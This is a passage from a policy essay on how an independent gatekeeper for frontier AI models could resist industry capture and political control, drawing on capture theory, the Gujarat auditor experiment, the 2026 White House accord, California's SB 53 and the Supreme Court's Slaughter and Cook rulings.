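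They apply the same strict standard to a famous letter of 1892, in which a railway lawyer, soon to be US attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the new federal railway commission. He wrote that its supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and that it would come to take the railways' view. The letter shows only what one man with a stake in the matter expected, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture. A leaked memo in which an AI company hoped for a friendly regulator would not prove capture either.

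The habit that Carpenter and Moss argue against goes back to the economist George Stigler, whose *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) held that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Stigler told researchers to infer a policy's real purpose from who gained and who lost. Another economist, Roger Noll, pointed out that every policy moves money around, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one.

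Inferring capture from who benefits can mislead, as a case from early radio shows. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, which spared existing stations from new competitors, and later writers treated the refusal as a classic case of capture. But historical work summarised in Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* found essentially no evidence that broadcasters had exerted improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

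The definition requires intent only on the industry's part. An honest official can therefore be part of a captured regime if a company has set out to mislead the agency. An official who favours the industry on their own initiative does not count as captured.

The test is hard to apply to frontier AI because there is no agreed description of the public interest. Carpenter suggested in the online magazine ProMarket that researchers could take one from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. But no federal statute specifies how safe a frontier model must be, so critics supply their own standard. Those who worry about catastrophe see light rules as capture, while those who worry about monopoly see licensing that way. Moss and Carpenter recognise both kinds. An industry may want barriers against newcomers, or it may want to weaken regulation. They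 call the second kind corrosive capture and think it is now more common. A developer can therefore be accused of capture whether it supports licensing or fights it, and it cannot refute the charge in either case. A law that set an acceptable level of risk would help settle such disputes and would also define when the gatekeeper should refuse.

Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a gatekeeper free of industry influence would prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year, at a cost of $3 billion in delays and salaries. If industry influence reduces the benefit by $4 billion, the country is still $3 billion better off than it would be without the gatekeeper. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, and it is sensible to repair the gatekeeper. If influence reduces the benefit by $8 billion, the country is $1 billion worse off. This is strong capture, and the government should abolish the gatekeeper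 or start again. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare.

This is less reassuring for frontier AI than for most industries. A mine inspectorate makes thousands of decisions, so it can give way on a few and still do most of its job. An AI gatekeeper might provide nearly all of its value by refusing one or two dangerous models in a decade, so giving way once could eliminate most of the benefit. A single lapse might not meet the definition of capture, which requires consistent or repeated steering.

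### How influence works when there are only a few developers

Stigler's explanation of capture starts from unequal stakes. In the earlier example, a delay costs the developer $2 billion. If its model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe, the expected harm is $5 billion, so the gatekeeper should refuse. But that harm is only about $15 for each of about 340 million Americans, too little for any of them to hire a lobbyist. The developer could spend $100 million on lobbying and still be $1.9 billion better off if it avoided the delay. Small groups also organise more easily than large ones, and the five or so frontier developers can agree on a position in one meeting.

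Moss and Carpenter report that political leadership and public concern shaped enforcement of US mine safety in ways that the industry's influence could not explain. An AI gatekeeper would probably find it easiest to refuse just after a serious incident, and hardest after several years without one.

A company with a lot at stake has a reason to influence its regulator, and hidden information gives it a way to do so. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this in *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991). In their model, a legislature sets a firm's terms without knowing whether the firm's costs are high or low, but an agency sometimes finds out. If the agency proves that costs are low, the legislature pays less and the firm loses its extra profit. The agency cannot forge proof but can withhold it, so the firm would offer it anything up to that profit to report that it found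 nothing. The legislature can outbid the firm by rewarding officials who bring proof, or it can reduce the extra profit so that the firm gains less from the agency's silence.

For AI, the hidden fact is a model's danger rather than a firm's costs. If exposing it would cause a delay costing $2 billion, a tester's silence is worth up to $2 billion to the developer, and no civil service bonus can match that. Reducing the developer's potential loss is more promising. If a tester finds a problem three months before a planned launch rather than the day before, the company has time to fix it and stands to lose much less. This is another argument for Toner's regular assessments.

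Regulators' need for information can also lead to industry-friendly decisions without any capture. When a subject is complex, even regulators who are pursuing the public interest have to rely on what companies tell them, and the companies benefit. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose analysis Moss and Carpenter draw on, finds that the result may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. A gatekeeper that accepted a developer's safety case because nobody else understood the model might therefore be making the best decision available to it. To avoid depending on the developer in this way, it would need to hire people who understood the model.

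People who can test frontier AI are scarce, and they move between employers. Moss and Carpenter think that regulators in the United States are rarely bought outright and that unspoken bargains are far more common, including those that come with the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate. An official who hopes to work at a company next year has a reason not to anger it now, though a reputation for finding real faults may also impress an employer. A long ban on taking industry jobs would remove the incentive to go easy on companies, but there are so few frontier developers that it would also rule out much of an AI tester's career, and some of the best candidates would never apply.

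*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists 18 writers and advisers. By the time it came out in November, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had gone to Anthropic, another of the 18 to OpenAI, and a third to a state agency, the California Office of Emergency Services. Cuéllar also wrote a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book on preventing capture. These moves aren't evidence that anyone slanted a conclusion, but they suggest that a rule limiting gatekeeping to people with no past or future tie to a developer would leave very few to do it.

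An industry can influence its regulators without promising them jobs. The legal scholar James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators absorb an industry's worldview so thoroughly that they believe advancing its agenda serves the public. The economist Luigi Zingales extends the worry to the academics on whom agencies rely for supposedly neutral advice. An AI gatekeeper would recruit from the same university departments as the developers, and its staff might share their assumptions about which risks are serious before any lobbying began. The remedies Moss and Carpenter list include appointing an official devil's advocate inside the agency to argue against the prevailing view, and reviewing the agency's failures to act as well as its actions. Such reviews would particularly suit a gatekeeper with a veto, because its mistakes would mostly be failures to use it. The gatekeeper could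 publish its reasons whenever it let through a model that had done badly in testing.

Evaluators also depend on developers because testing an unreleased model requires the developer's permission and often its computers and engineers. An evaluator whose access rests on a voluntary agreement, as CAISI's does, risks losing it after a harsh report. Public funding alone would not make such an evaluator independent, because the developer could still withdraw access. A legal right of access would do more to protect the evaluator's independence.

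### Evidence of capture in AI policy

Kevin Wei and three colleagues made an early attempt to study this in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), interviewing 17 experts on US AI policy. The experts worried most that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals and neglected others. Fifteen of the 17 cited companies' power to set the agenda as a channel of influence, 13 cited advocacy such as lobbying, 10 cited influence over academics and 9 cited control of information. Interviews are good for identifying such channels, but they cannot show that one of them changed a particular policy, which is what Carpenter and Moss would want to know.

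The presidential order of June 2026 is a better test because it can be compared with an earlier draft. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, the draft Politico published on 22 May proposed a 90-day review window. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days. Defense One covered the signed order under the headline *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

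Policy clearly moved towards what the industry would want. If early access delayed a launch day for day, the 60 days removed would be worth about $1.3 billion to a developer, at the earlier example's $22 million a day. There is also some evidence of deliberate action. Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted by PPC Land, said that Trump had been due to sign the stricter version in late May but held off after pushback from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. But this is one outsider's account, and Trump may have had other reasons for choosing 30 days. Nobody has shown how long testers need, and if 30 days is enough to find what matters, the public lost little. The episode looks like corrosive influence, but the evidence falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard.

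Such cases are harder to judge because the testing framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot compare what companies asked for with what they got. On 9 September a group of AI policy advocates wrote to Trump asking for its release. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the government should publish the framework and develop it in the open. Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, since a developer that knew the questions could prepare its model for them, but that reason hardly applies to the rules on who tests and for how long.

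### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Evidence about who should pay an inspector is much firmer, and the best of it comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, but the rules placed limits on auditors. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

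Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Interviewees said that a plant could buy one for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that disclosed their payments reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements.

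Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different approach, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the rest stayed under the existing rules.

Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant could not replace. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements at an average plant and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit,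 the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the plants' auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the legal limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but the colleges measured 59 percent of them above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, the audit reports showed about 85 percent of readings meeting the standard, when about 56 percent actually did.

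The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Some cheating continued, since 39 percent of particle readings under the new rules fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the remeasurements.

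The plants also polluted less under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, seem to have made most of the cuts. This suggests that plants responded much more to what the regulator punished than to the legal limit.

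Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had some effect. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without remeasurement, a plant could pay the auditor on the side. If plants chose their own auditors, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency, even with remeasurement. Assigning auditors by lot achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the work.

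### Would the same reform work for AI audits?

Any auditor whose client can take its business elsewhere would face the same incentives as auditors in the old Gujarat system. Credit ratings, which are meant to tell investors how safe a bond is, provide similar evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, that rated the same companies. The agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

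Gujarat's experience also suggests that rotation, a popular proposal to make companies change auditors every few years, may not be enough. The state already had a three-year limit, but auditors still filed dishonest reports. An auditor that lost one plant could be hired by another that had heard it was lenient. With only a handful of AI developers, such reputations would spread even faster.

Remeasurement is harder to transfer. Two teams that sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, and a legal limit tells them what the numbers mean. Two teams that test a frontier model may choose different tasks, reach different conclusions and both be competent. This matters because an auditor will only fear a second team that can expose a false report. Suppose the auditor gains g from a falsely clean report and loses L if a recheck exposes it. If a recheck takes place with probability q and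 exposes the falsehood with probability d, honesty pays when

q × d × L > g

Gujarat rechecked 20 percent of readings. If a recheck always exposed a false report, the penalty had to be more than five times the gain to deter false reporting. If AI audits were rechecked at the same rate but a recheck exposed only 30 percent of false reports, the penalty would have to be about 17 times the gain. But there are so few frontier developers that a second team could recheck every audit, which Gujarat's regulator, with some 20,000 plants to watch, could hardly have done. The penalty would then have to be just over three times the gain.

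Small numbers are less helpful for choosing auditors. The experiment had at least 34 audit firms each year. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model, and a lottery among them might well pick one that already sells services to the developer or depends on it for access. The assigning body would have to exclude organisations with such conflicts, and might then have none left to assign.

Gujarat's auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its boilers gently on the day. An AI developer could similarly give the auditor a specially prepared version of a model and release a different one. The auditor would need to confirm that the released model was the one it had audited, and surprise visits would help.

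Gujarat's auditors had no power to close a plant, but they reported to a regulator that did. In the year before the experiment, about one in ten plants in the sample had its water or electricity cut off. The experiment is therefore evidence about honest reports to an authority that already punished offenders. We can infer little from it about what honest reports would achieve without such an authority.

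### The auditors of the White House accord

The six companies that signed the September accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord calls for. A company first sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and use. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended, and an external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

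The accord is formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball calls it a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump described it as morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

Each company hires its own auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old rules, and can presumably hire a different one when the contract ends. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could review controls it had helped to design. It could also agree to a narrow assignment that left out the main risks, and customers might then mistake its favourable report for a judgement on the whole system. Desai's company sells AI audits and could gain from rules that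 kept out less qualified competitors, but the accord does leave these questions open.

A commentary by another auditor, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that rules would also protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. The prices in Gujarat support this, since an auditor who really took the samples could not compete at 24,000 rupees. Publishing what AI companies pay for their audits, and how many hours of testing they get for it, would be an easy way to spot the same problem.

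The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for internal standards, so a company can choose its auditor before deciding what the auditor will check. The company will also write those standards itself. Stan reports that the companies only "aim" to hold the board committee's first meeting by the end of January.

Under the accord, even a scrupulous auditor would check only whether a company's controls are working, and controls can work as designed on a model that is too dangerous to release. The auditor also has no power to stop a launch. A board committee could press the company to stop one, but the committee's members are directors of the company that wants to launch.

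In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step, though it leaves questions open. An outside auditor may notice faults that an internal team has stopped seeing. If a board ignores an auditor's written warning, that warning could also be damaging evidence in a later lawsuit. This risk gives directors a reason to act on warnings, but it also gives companies a reason to prefer auditors who put little in writing.

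### California's approach

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies on disclosure, an approach Ziosi calls "trust but verify". The state trusts developers, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, and it gives public bodies the power to check the developers' claims.

As passed in 2025, the act does not require a developer to hire an outside auditor. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when it releases a new frontier model, say how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none could comply by saying so. The act lets the developer choose, pay and dismiss its evaluators, and gives them no power to delay a release.

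The act's strength is that the state attorney general, who is outside the company, can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for violations such as a false statement or a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. That penalty is small compared with a delay that costs $2 billion, and the company still writes the framework. But a developer that misreports an evaluator's findings takes a legal risk, and the act also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. Ziosi and colleagues think California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

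The table compares the arrangements. Under the new rules, the Gujarat plants could not replace an assigned auditor. AI companies would probably dislike this feature most.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can act on a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The state regulator |
| Gujarat, new rules | The researchers, by lot | A central fund | The state regulator |
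| White House accord | The company | The company | The company and its board |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, if it uses one | The developer | The developer; the attorney general if it breaks the act |

The six companies could adopt most of the Gujarat reform without waiting for Congress. They could pay into a common fund, let an outside body assign the auditors and set the fees, and agree not to end a contract early because of an unwelcome finding. A second team could recheck each audit, and both reports could go to CAISI and the board at the same time. This would be much better than letting evaluators certify themselves, as Anthropic's leaked draft bill would.

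The hard part is deciding who should run the fund. The companies, which have already agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, could run it together, but they would all benefit from lenient auditors. A government office would not have that incentive, but it could send a hostile auditor to a company the president disliked and a lenient one to a company he favoured, unless the president could not choose or dismiss the people who assigned the auditors.

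## Independence from governments: appointment, dismissal and money

A president who can appoint and dismiss a gatekeeper's leaders can steer its decisions. People who want to prevent this usually want the gatekeeper to be independent of the politicians currently in office. Independence from the state itself is different, because most gatekeepers would rely on the state to enforce a refusal. Judges also rely on the state to enforce their rulings, but people call them independent because ministers cannot tell them how to rule.

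Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, call an agency politically independent to the extent that it makes its day-to-day decisions without threats or inducements from politicians and without considering what politicians would prefer. Under this definition, a legislature can still create the agency, set its goals and judge its record.

A gatekeeper of this kind would not be neutral between countries. An American commission that took no orders from the White House would still apply American law, and Congress might require it to favour American companies.

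### Five levers

A government that dislikes a regulator's decisions can replace the regulator's leaders, cut its budget, give it orders or change the law. The table lists these methods, with the protections of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, as an example.

| Lever | How a government can use it | Protection at the Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Choose people who share its views, or decline to reappoint those who don't | The Senate must confirm the seven governors, who serve staggered 14-year terms |
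| Dismissal | Remove an official who refuses, or threaten to | The president may remove a governor only "for cause" |
| Budget | Cut the money for staff and testing | The Federal Reserve sets its own budget |
| Instructions | Tell the body what to decide, or overturn its decision | A committee that includes representatives of privately owned regional banks sets monetary policy |
| Repeal | Rewrite or abolish the body by statute | None |

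Staggered terms limit how quickly a government can appoint a majority of a body's members. With seven seats and 14-year terms, one seat opens every two years if nobody leaves early, so a president needs about seven years to appoint a majority. A five-member AI commission with five-year terms would have a vacancy every year, so a president could appoint a majority within a single term.

A government can instruct an agency without intervening in a particular case. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, one of Trump's executive orders directs the heads of independent agencies to align their priorities with the administration's policy goals. The order also puts the agencies' cost-benefit analysis under White House oversight.

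The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi turned such levers into an index of formal independence. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) explains that the index scores an agency's statute on features such as the length of the head's term, the grounds for dismissal, the source of the budget and whether anyone can overturn the agency's decisions. For example, a longer term scores higher than a short one, and fees from industry score higher than a government grant.

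Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, used data from 175 agencies to see which of these provisions tend to occur together. Whether the head served a fixed term distinguished strongly between agencies with much and little formal independence (a score of 1.16), but who controlled the budget hardly did (0.16). An agency whose head has a secure post is therefore only slightly more likely than others to control its own money. A legislature that copied a typical statute for an AI gatekeeper could easily protect the gatekeeper's head without protecting its testing budget.

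### Whether formal protection works

Early evidence showed only a weak link between regulators' formal independence and their actual independence. Martino Maggetti scored 16 European regulators on their actual independence, using signs such as how often people moved between the agency and politics and how much politicians influenced its budget. Formal independence explained about 5 percent of the variation in these scores. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, was more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's was less so. Gilardi and Maggetti conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. But 16 cases are too few to rule out a large effect, since the estimated slope was 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43.

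Hanretty and Koop collected data on the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries. They could not observe political pressure directly, so they measured how often an agency's head changed within six months of a change of government, and how quickly its heads turned over in general. They compared agencies while holding constant the rule of law and the number of veto players, meaning parties or institutions whose agreement a government needs before it can act.

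Agencies with more formal independence had modestly more actual independence. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence raised actual independence by about 0.2, on a scale where agencies typically differed from the average by 0.8. A similar increase in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, raised it about twice as much. To become as independent as BaFin, the Greek financial regulator would have needed one of the strongest statutes in the sample and a rule of law as strong as Norway's.

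Even this modest effect depends on the controls and the time window used. Without the controls, the correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03. When Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a new government instead of six, the effect of formal independence narrowly missed the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance.

Departures are also an imperfect sign of pressure, because an obedient official may keep the job for decades. Hanretty and Koop looked for such officials among the longest-serving heads and found little evidence of them. Valfrid Paulsson, the longest-serving head in the sample, ran Sweden's environmental agency and successfully opposed a government plan to dam a river. Cases like this suggest that a body can be independent of those who could withdraw its power.

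When governments replaced an official for political reasons, they usually waited for the term to end and declined to renew it; they seldom dismissed anyone. Portugal's government declined to renew the term of the head of its competition authority, who had quarrelled with ministers over his aggressive treatment of former state utilities. A single long, non-renewable term would remove this option, though the gatekeeper would also lose good people when their terms ended.

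These results are a reason to give an AI gatekeeper statutory protection, but they come from agencies that mostly handle routine business. A government that leaves its telecoms regulator alone for years might still intervene over one model that its generals wanted. Hanretty and Koop found no sign that politically prominent agencies were less independent, but they measured the prominence of the whole ministry, so their finding is weak evidence about a single decision worth billions of dollars.

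### Why a government might tie its own hands

*The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) gives two reasons why governments hand power to independent regulators. A government may want investors to believe its promises, or it may fear that a successor will undo its policies. Both could apply to AI. A company planning a $10 billion training run would like to know that the next president will not block its model out of spite, and a cautious government might want its safety rules to outlast an election.

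The best-known argument for making such a promise binding comes from central banking. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff published a model of a government that wants low inflation but also wants output above its normal level. Workers and companies agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. Unexpectedly high inflation makes labour cheaper and raises output, so the government is tempted to inflate once wages are fixed. Workers foresee this and ask for higher wages. The country ends up with more inflation and, on average, no extra output.

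Rogoff's solution was to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, and to give up the power to overrule that person. In a simplified version of the model, the decision-maker tries to minimise

(output gap − k)² + w × inflation²

Here the output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, k is the gap the government would like, and w measures dislike of inflation. If each point of unexpected inflation raises output by one point, average inflation is k/w. With k = 2 and w = 1, average inflation is 2 percent. A banker with w = 2 would halve it to 1 percent without changing average output.

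The banker should not care only about inflation, though, because economies suffer shocks, such as a jump in oil prices, and such a banker would do nothing to cushion output. Suppose that shocks would typically move output by about 3.7 percent if nobody responded, and that we judge the results by society's preferences, with w = 1. The expected loss is 14.75 if the decision-maker shares those preferences and 12.5 if the banker dislikes inflation twice as much. It rises to 17.5 if the banker cares only about inflation, which is worse than leaving the decision with the government.

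An AI gatekeeper could face a similar temptation, even with the best intentions. In the earlier example, a delay costs $2 billion and a catastrophe would do $500 billion of harm. Suppose a developer can spend $100 million on safety work that cuts the risk from 0.3 to 0.1 percent. The work is well worth doing, because it lowers the expected harm from $1.5 billion to $0.5 billion. But if the developer skips it and presents a finished model, a gatekeeper that weighs the costs fairly will approve the model, because the expected harm of $1.5 billion is less than the $2 billion cost of delay. A developer that foresees this will skip the safety work to save the $100 million.

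A gatekeeper that counted harm double would put the model's harm at $3 billion and refuse it. The developer would therefore do the safety work first, and the gatekeeper would then put the harm at $1 billion and approve the model. The government gains by appointing someone more cautious than itself and then not interfering. But a gatekeeper that counted harm twenty times over would be too cautious. It would put the improved model's harm at $10 billion and refuse that too, so the developer would have no reason to do the safety work.

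### How far the analogy with central banks holds

Congress gave the Federal Reserve goals that people can check: maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so although a central banker can ignore politicians, everyone can see when prices rise too fast, and Congress can respond.

Nobody publishes a monthly figure for AI danger, and experts do not agree on how to construct one. A record without catastrophes would be weak evidence that a gatekeeper was competent. If a careless gatekeeper approved ten models a year, each with a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 78 percent chance of no catastrophe in five years. If none occurred, the public could not tell this gatekeeper from a competent one, or from one that had refused many harmless models.

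A rate-setting committee also moves interest rates in small steps and can correct a mistake at its next meeting. An AI gatekeeper would make a few large decisions, and could not reverse its approval of a model once the developer had published the weights.

Gilardi and Maggetti explain that economists who study central banks distinguish the freedom to choose goals from the freedom to choose how to reach them. If Congress sets the goal, an independent central bank mainly decides how to reach it. An AI gatekeeper without a legislated standard would also decide how much danger the public should accept. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in his separate opinion in the *Slaughter* case, suggested that policymaking "almost always requires tradeoffs between competing values", even when technical experts do it. Experts in testing models would still have to make a value judgment about how many lives are worth risking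 for a faster cure for a disease.

The analogy therefore supports a narrower kind of independence, in which a legislature would decide what level of risk is acceptable and an independent gatekeeper would decide whether a particular model exceeds it. This would still be harder than steering inflation, because the gatekeeper would have to estimate the risk partly by judgement. Central banking also doesn't offer firm proof that independence works. Hanretty and Koop describe the research on whether independence improves policy outcomes, most of it about central banks, as inconclusive.

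### *Trump v. Slaughter*

American constitutional law now limits how far Congress can restrict a president's power to dismiss officials. In March 2025 Trump fired the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The FTC's statute allowed a president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued over her dismissal.

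In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts held that the removal protection violated the separation of powers. He reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who needs help to use it and so must be free to remove helpers he does not trust. Roberts found support in a decision of the First Congress in 1789 and in *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 case about a postmaster. He also argued that voters know whom to blame when one elected person answers for all these officials.

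To reach this result, the majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had upheld the same protection at the same commission. The 1935 Court had regarded the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts replied that an agency uses executive power when it enforces a law against private parties. He pointed to the FTC's powers to write binding rules, decide cases against companies and sue for penalties. A gatekeeper that licensed or blocked AI models would use similar powers, so the ruling would almost certainly apply to its head.

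Roberts also doubted that removal protection keeps politics out, arguing that officials who don't have to fear the president often become more obedient to Congress. This is a reasonable worry for an AI gatekeeper, since members of Congress could threaten its budget on behalf of a developer with a large office in their state.

In a dissent quoted by the ABA Journal, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the majority had replaced "90 years of proven, workable practice" with a half-baked theory. Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried that the president could now use independent agencies' broad powers to make rules and decide disputes. Congress had granted those powers perhaps because it believed no president would control them. This should trouble anyone drafting an AI licensing law, because a power that seems safe with five experts seems less safe if the president can replace them all.

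The majority left open whether removal protection can survive at a body that exercises no executive power, and it did not decide the position of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) points out that the decision does not directly address lower-ranking officers and civil servants, though it gives presidents an argument for removing them too.

### *Trump v. Cook* and the Federal Reserve exception

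On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, while the case over her dismissal continued. Trump had tried to fire her over an allegation that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before taking office, and lower courts had kept her in post.

The immediate ground was that Cook had a legal right to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond, and a social media post calling on her to resign did not provide them. The justices did not decide whether the allegation was true or whether it would justify removing her, and Trump may try again using a proper procedure.

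Roberts, again writing for the majority, also held that the protection was constitutional and that "cause" must mean something substantial. A court should ask whether the alleged misconduct shows that a governor is unfit for the post, or whether the president merely wants someone more congenial. If any past misstep were enough for removal, he wrote, knowing this would weigh on governors when they voted. The view that a threat can work without being carried out rests on the same reasoning. Roberts accepted that reasoning for central bankers, but in *Slaughter* he treated an official's dependence on the president as democratic accountability.

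Roberts based the distinction on history. The founders had set up the First Bank of the United States in 1791 beyond the president's control because they knew what happens when people suspect politicians of manipulating the currency. Congress did the same with the Second Bank in 1816. Roberts saw the Federal Reserve as the successor to both banks, more powerful but built on the same principle.

An AI regulator would have a weaker claim to the same exception. Roberts wrote that the central bank need not stay exactly as it was in the eighteenth century, but the principle he drew from the early banks was that politics should not interfere with monetary policy, and there is no comparable tradition for testing software. The practical reasons for the exception still fit AI quite well, because politicians may prefer a quick gain to long-term safety, and companies and the public need to trust that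 nobody is favouring the president's friends.

Congress could not easily avoid this by giving the job to the Federal Reserve. Roberts cautioned in a footnote that the ruling did not suggest Congress could give the central bank new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Deciding whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon would be such a power.

Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majorities in both *Slaughter* and *Cook*. Even if the three *Slaughter* dissenters supported an exception for AI, they would need two more votes. Kavanaugh wrote that the most important point for constitutional purposes was the Federal Reserve's distinct historical tradition. An AI commission has no such tradition, so its lawyer would have to persuade him, or one of the justices who dissented in *Cook*, to accept an exception anyway.

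### What remains possible in the United States

Sunstein, who proposed an AI Regulatory Commission ten weeks after the rulings, considers it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress could make the commission independent. He prefers a group of commissioners to a single head because a group deliberates more and brings more perspectives. The commission might generally have to weigh the costs and benefits of its rules. In certain cases it might also have to consult the secretaries of defence and state and the White House budget director, which would give the administration a formal say even if the commissioners were secure in their posts.

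He also raises the possibility that the law could make AI companies fund the commission, but does not settle the question. A compulsory levy would make the commission less dependent on Congress's yearly budget. It need not make the commission dependent on developers, as long as no company could reduce its payment after an unwelcome decision. Such a levy could also have helped CAISI, which has $10 million a year.

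None of this would stop a president from firing the commissioners. Fixed terms would not help because, as Roberts noted in *Cook*, a term without removal protection only limits how long an official can serve. A rule requiring members from both parties would not help much either. Trump's dismissals left only Republicans on the FTC, and a president can leave the other party's seats empty. Trump has also dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the closest existing model for Sunstein's proposal.

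That leaves Sunstein's fallback, an unenforceable promise by the president. A president might keep it because breaking it would look bad, or because an independent commission could take the blame for unpopular refusals. But the promise would not bind the next president. And when a refusal threatened something the president badly wanted, the commission would need the promise but the president would be most likely to break it.

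Gadinis goes further and would rather have a standard-setter outside government, with auditors who check companies against its standards. He cites a post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis reads this as a warning about who would control any federal regulator, while most people in Washington saw it as an obstacle to regulation.

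He is right about formal independence, at least for an agency that can block a model. But such an agency might not always obey the president. The European evidence shows that regulators act more independently than their statutes suggest. A president who fires a commissioner over a refusal attracts attention, needs the Senate to confirm a permanent replacement, and may face a court that requires reasons for the new decision. These consequences could deter a president, but not one who expected to gain enough from a model's release.

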